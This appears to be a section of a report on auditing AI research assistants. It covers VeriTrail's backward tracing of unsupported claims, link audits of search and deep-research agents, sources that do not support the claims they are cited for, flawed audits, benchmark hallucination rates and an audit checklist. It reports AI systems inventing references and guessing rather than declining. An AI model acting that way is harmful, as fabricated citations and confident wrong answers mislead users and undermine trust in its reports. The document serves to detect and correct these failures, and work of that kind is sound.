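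Checking every intermediate text may mean checking a huge number of them. In one dataset mentioned in Microsoft's *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, the record of each process contained an average of 114,368 pieces of text. *VeriTrail* instead starts from the finished answer and works backwards, so it checks only claims that reached the reader.

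Their method represents the process as a graph. Every piece of text is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the model had the first text in front of it when it wrote the second. The source passages have no arrows leading into them, and the final answer has none leading out. VeriTrail checks each claim as follows:

1. A program splits the texts that fed directly into the answer into sentences and numbers them.
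2. A language model picks the numbers of the sentences that strongly suggest the claim is true or false, and summarises them. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the list of evidence can't include an invented sentence.
3. A language model judges the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If step 2 found no sentences, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported".
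4. If the claim passed or the verdict was inconclusive, the next round reads only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. If it failed, the next round reads the inputs of every text just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
5. The process stops when it reaches the source or when the claim has failed a set number of rounds in a row.

Suppose a system turns the trial's passages into notes, the notes into a summary and the summary into a report. The report says that most people who left the trial did so because of side effects. VeriTrail stops after two failures in a row.

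| Round | Text checked | What it says about the withdrawals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary | Eleven left, mostly because of side effects | Fully supported |
| 2 | Notes | Eleven withdrew before week 8 | Not fully supported |
| 3 | Passage B | Eleven participants withdrew before week 8 | Not fully supported |

VeriTrail looks for the last round in which the claim had full support. That was round 1, and the evidence came from the summary, so the model probably introduced the error when it wrote the summary. Rewriting the report would not fix the error, because the next report would use the same summary.

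If a claim fails every check, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final answer. In one of Microsoft's examples, an answer listed the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries as one cause of slow car sales in China. One of the intermediate texts linked battery repair to slow car sales, and an earlier one linked it to China's electric-car market. VeriTrail found that neither fully supported the claim, so it attributed the error to the answer.

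Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. They compared it mainly with a search that gave a judge the 15 passages most similar to the claim, with a small verifier, and with two models that read the books or articles directly. In each cell below, the first percentage is for books and the second is for news.

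| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one failure | 84.6 / 83.0 | 86.5 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 55.1 |
| VeriTrail, stops after three failures in a row | 83.6 / 76.3 | 70.8 / 55.9 | 75.6 / 84.5 |
| Search and judge | 76.5 / 74.0 | 69.8 / 57.5 | 39.6 / 66.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 69.0 / 69.4 | 60.4 / 43.3 | 29.9 / 75.3 |
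| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.8 / 57.6 | 31.2 / 70.1 | 33.7 / 29.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.2 / 61.5 | 17.7 / 29.1 | 68.0 / 60.7 |

VeriTrail did best on both datasets, even though the researchers tuned the plain search and the small verifier for their best results. Its lead over the plain search shrinks to about two points on the news dataset when VeriTrail requires three failures. GPT-4.1 Mini missed more than 80% of the unsupported claims about books when it had the whole book in its prompt. But the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may handle long texts better.

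The two VeriTrail rows also show the measured effect of repeated checks. The table's rates imply that about 14% of the book claims were unsupported. Per 1,000 claims, stopping after one failure would catch 118 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 149 others. Requiring three failures would cut the wrong flags to 31 but catch only 96 unsupported claims. If the rounds made independent mistakes, three failures in a row would wrongly flag only about four claims. The comparison is rough because the rounds check different texts, but it fits the warning that repeated checks share errors.

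These scores measure how well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims, but not how often it identifies the right stage, which is its main advantage over a search. Microsoft uses it only for research.

Yu and colleagues note that agents may store what they write in memory, where an unsupported claim can become context for later work. If a checker then treats the agent's notes as a source, it will approve that claim because the notes contain it. The system therefore has to record which texts came from a tool or document and which ones a model wrote, and only the original documents and tool results should count as sources. It also has to save every intermediate text along with its inputs, since VeriTrail can't trace unrecorded steps.

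Tracing back from the answer is a compromise between checking each step and checking only the end. It takes far less work than checking every intermediate text, and unlike an ordinary final check, it shows the builder which stage to fix. However, unlike a check during writing, it doesn't stop the model from building on an error.

### Dead links and invented ones

The major providers have built web search into their models, and all of them offer a "deep research" mode, in which an agent searches repeatedly and writes a long report with links. Outsiders can audit these links without access to the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) audits the links from ten systems that answered up to 100 research questions each.

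A program tried to open every link. If a page didn't load, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. A dead link with an archived copy counted as stale, and one without a copy counted as hallucinated. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Dead | Of all links, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
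| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with a simple search, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The result is therefore better evidence about Gemini's agent than about research agents in general.

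The definition of a hallucinated link is also imperfect, because some links in the last column may have led to real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. Rao and colleagues nevertheless describe their rates as lower bounds, mainly because they left out pages that block automated visitors.

Averages can hide large differences between subjects. In a larger test of 168,021 links, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% on healthcare and medicine. A company that audits its assistant only on general questions could miss a problem in its medical answers.

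Dead links are easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify about a fifth of the final links for GPT-5.1 and Claude, but on closer inspection, 89% of a sample of such links led to pages a person could probably reach.

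Part of the improvement may have come from citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question in the larger test and 11.1 when it had the tool, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. The tool also requires a capable model. GPT-5-nano called it but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 48 hallucinated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database of references can still invent or corrupt a reference while it processes the search results. It is safer to let the model choose only a record's number and have a program copy the reference, much as VeriTrail does with sentences.

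### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link shows only that a page exists. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested whether the records cited in 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents exist and whether they support the claims. Only about 35 citations, or 0.7%, were fabricated. According to the paper, checking only whether the records exist would give the false impression that the citations were excellent.

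*BizSage* (2026), which describes a research agent of the same name, found a similar gap when it audited all the citations in 20 literature surveys by each of several systems. The audit checked each cited work against Crossref, a registry of publications, and people reviewed those that had no match. InternAgent-1.5, a competing system, invented only five references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields, which a count of fake references would miss. BizSage invented none of its 894 references. Its developers ran the audit, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

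Stronger models still have a version of this problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Anthropic found that the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews but showed failures of judgement, such as "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance". The finding concerns research planning and doesn't include how often these failures occurred, but it suggests that relevance will still need checking after invented references become rare.

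The natural comparison for an AI tool's references is references written by people, which also contain errors. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) cites earlier research that found errors in 20% of published citations. That figure includes wrong page numbers and misspelled names as well as misrepresented sources, so it can't be compared directly with a rate of invented links. An audit of an AI tool is more informative if the same reviewers also check text that people wrote for the same purpose, without knowing which text is which.

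### When the audit is wrong

An automatic audit can report errors that it caused itself. The first pass of *OpenBioRQ* overstated fabrication more than tenfold because the database temporarily refused some requests and the program counted every refusal as a missing record. The corrected version puts failed lookups in a third category and retries them.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier version of its findings. The first version examined 50 survey papers about language models and reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the rest of the data, a recheck showed that the result did not hold. The checking program had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space can break a valid identifier and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to an unknown work.

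Both mistakes made the problem look worse than it was, but an audit can also make a product look better than it is if the judge model accepts partial support. The remedy for either kind of mistake is to test the audit on a small set of citations that people have already checked, including some with planted errors, before using it on thousands.

### What the current figures measure

Most of the controlled experiments on step checking used models far smaller than those in today's leading products. Recent hallucination rates exist for the leading models, but they measure a different property. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The GPT-6.2 figures below come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others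 from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate in the first row seems to be the share of questions on which a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, out of those it fails to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate on the other 42% means about five wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's overall score of 54 fits this reading, because it is roughly the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

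The same arithmetic shows why a lower rate isn't always better. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score of 48 and 50% rate imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is more right answers than Carbon would give, but more than three times as many wrong ones. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra on accuracy alone, but accuracy doesn't measure how often a model guesses.

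These rates don't measure how well the models stick to documents. A model that guesses about obscure facts may still copy passage B correctly. The tendency to guess could matter more when the documents don't contain the answer, as with the reasons behind the withdrawals, but the test doesn't measure that. Newer models can also get worse in other ways. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about software because it more often left out key facts. A support check would not detect these omissions because it verifies only what the answer states.

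For these reasons, the builder of a document assistant has to measure its error rate on the product's own documents rather than infer it from a public ranking.

### An audit checklist

1. **Write down the standard.** State which documents count as sources, which version is current, and whether a true statement without a source is an error.
2. **Sample real requests.** Include every important subject and some questions that the documents don't answer. Report each subject separately.
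3. **Save the whole run.** Keep the passages as they stood at the time, the intermediate texts with their inputs, the checker's verdicts and the action the system took.
4. **Check each citation at several levels.** Does the source exist? Are its details right? Do the quoted words appear in it? Is it relevant, and has anyone retracted it? Does it support the whole claim?
5. **Have people label unflagged claims too.** Flagged claims reveal false alarms but not misses. If 1.2% of the unflagged details are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about one. Even 300 unflagged details without an error are compatible with a true rate of about 1%.
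6. **Calculate how many flags are right at the product's own error rate.** Do it again after changing the model, because fewer errors mean a larger share of false alarms.
7. **Test the audit on known cases.** Use citations that people have already checked and add some planted errors. Count failed lookups as unknown and try them again.
8. **Change a fact in a passage.** The answer should change to match.
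9. **Compare the actions with the policy.** Look for answers that the system should have withheld and for correct answers that it blocked.
10. **Find where each confirmed error began.** Correct the search, the notes, the summary or the answer accordingly, then run the same requests again to see whether the final text has improved.
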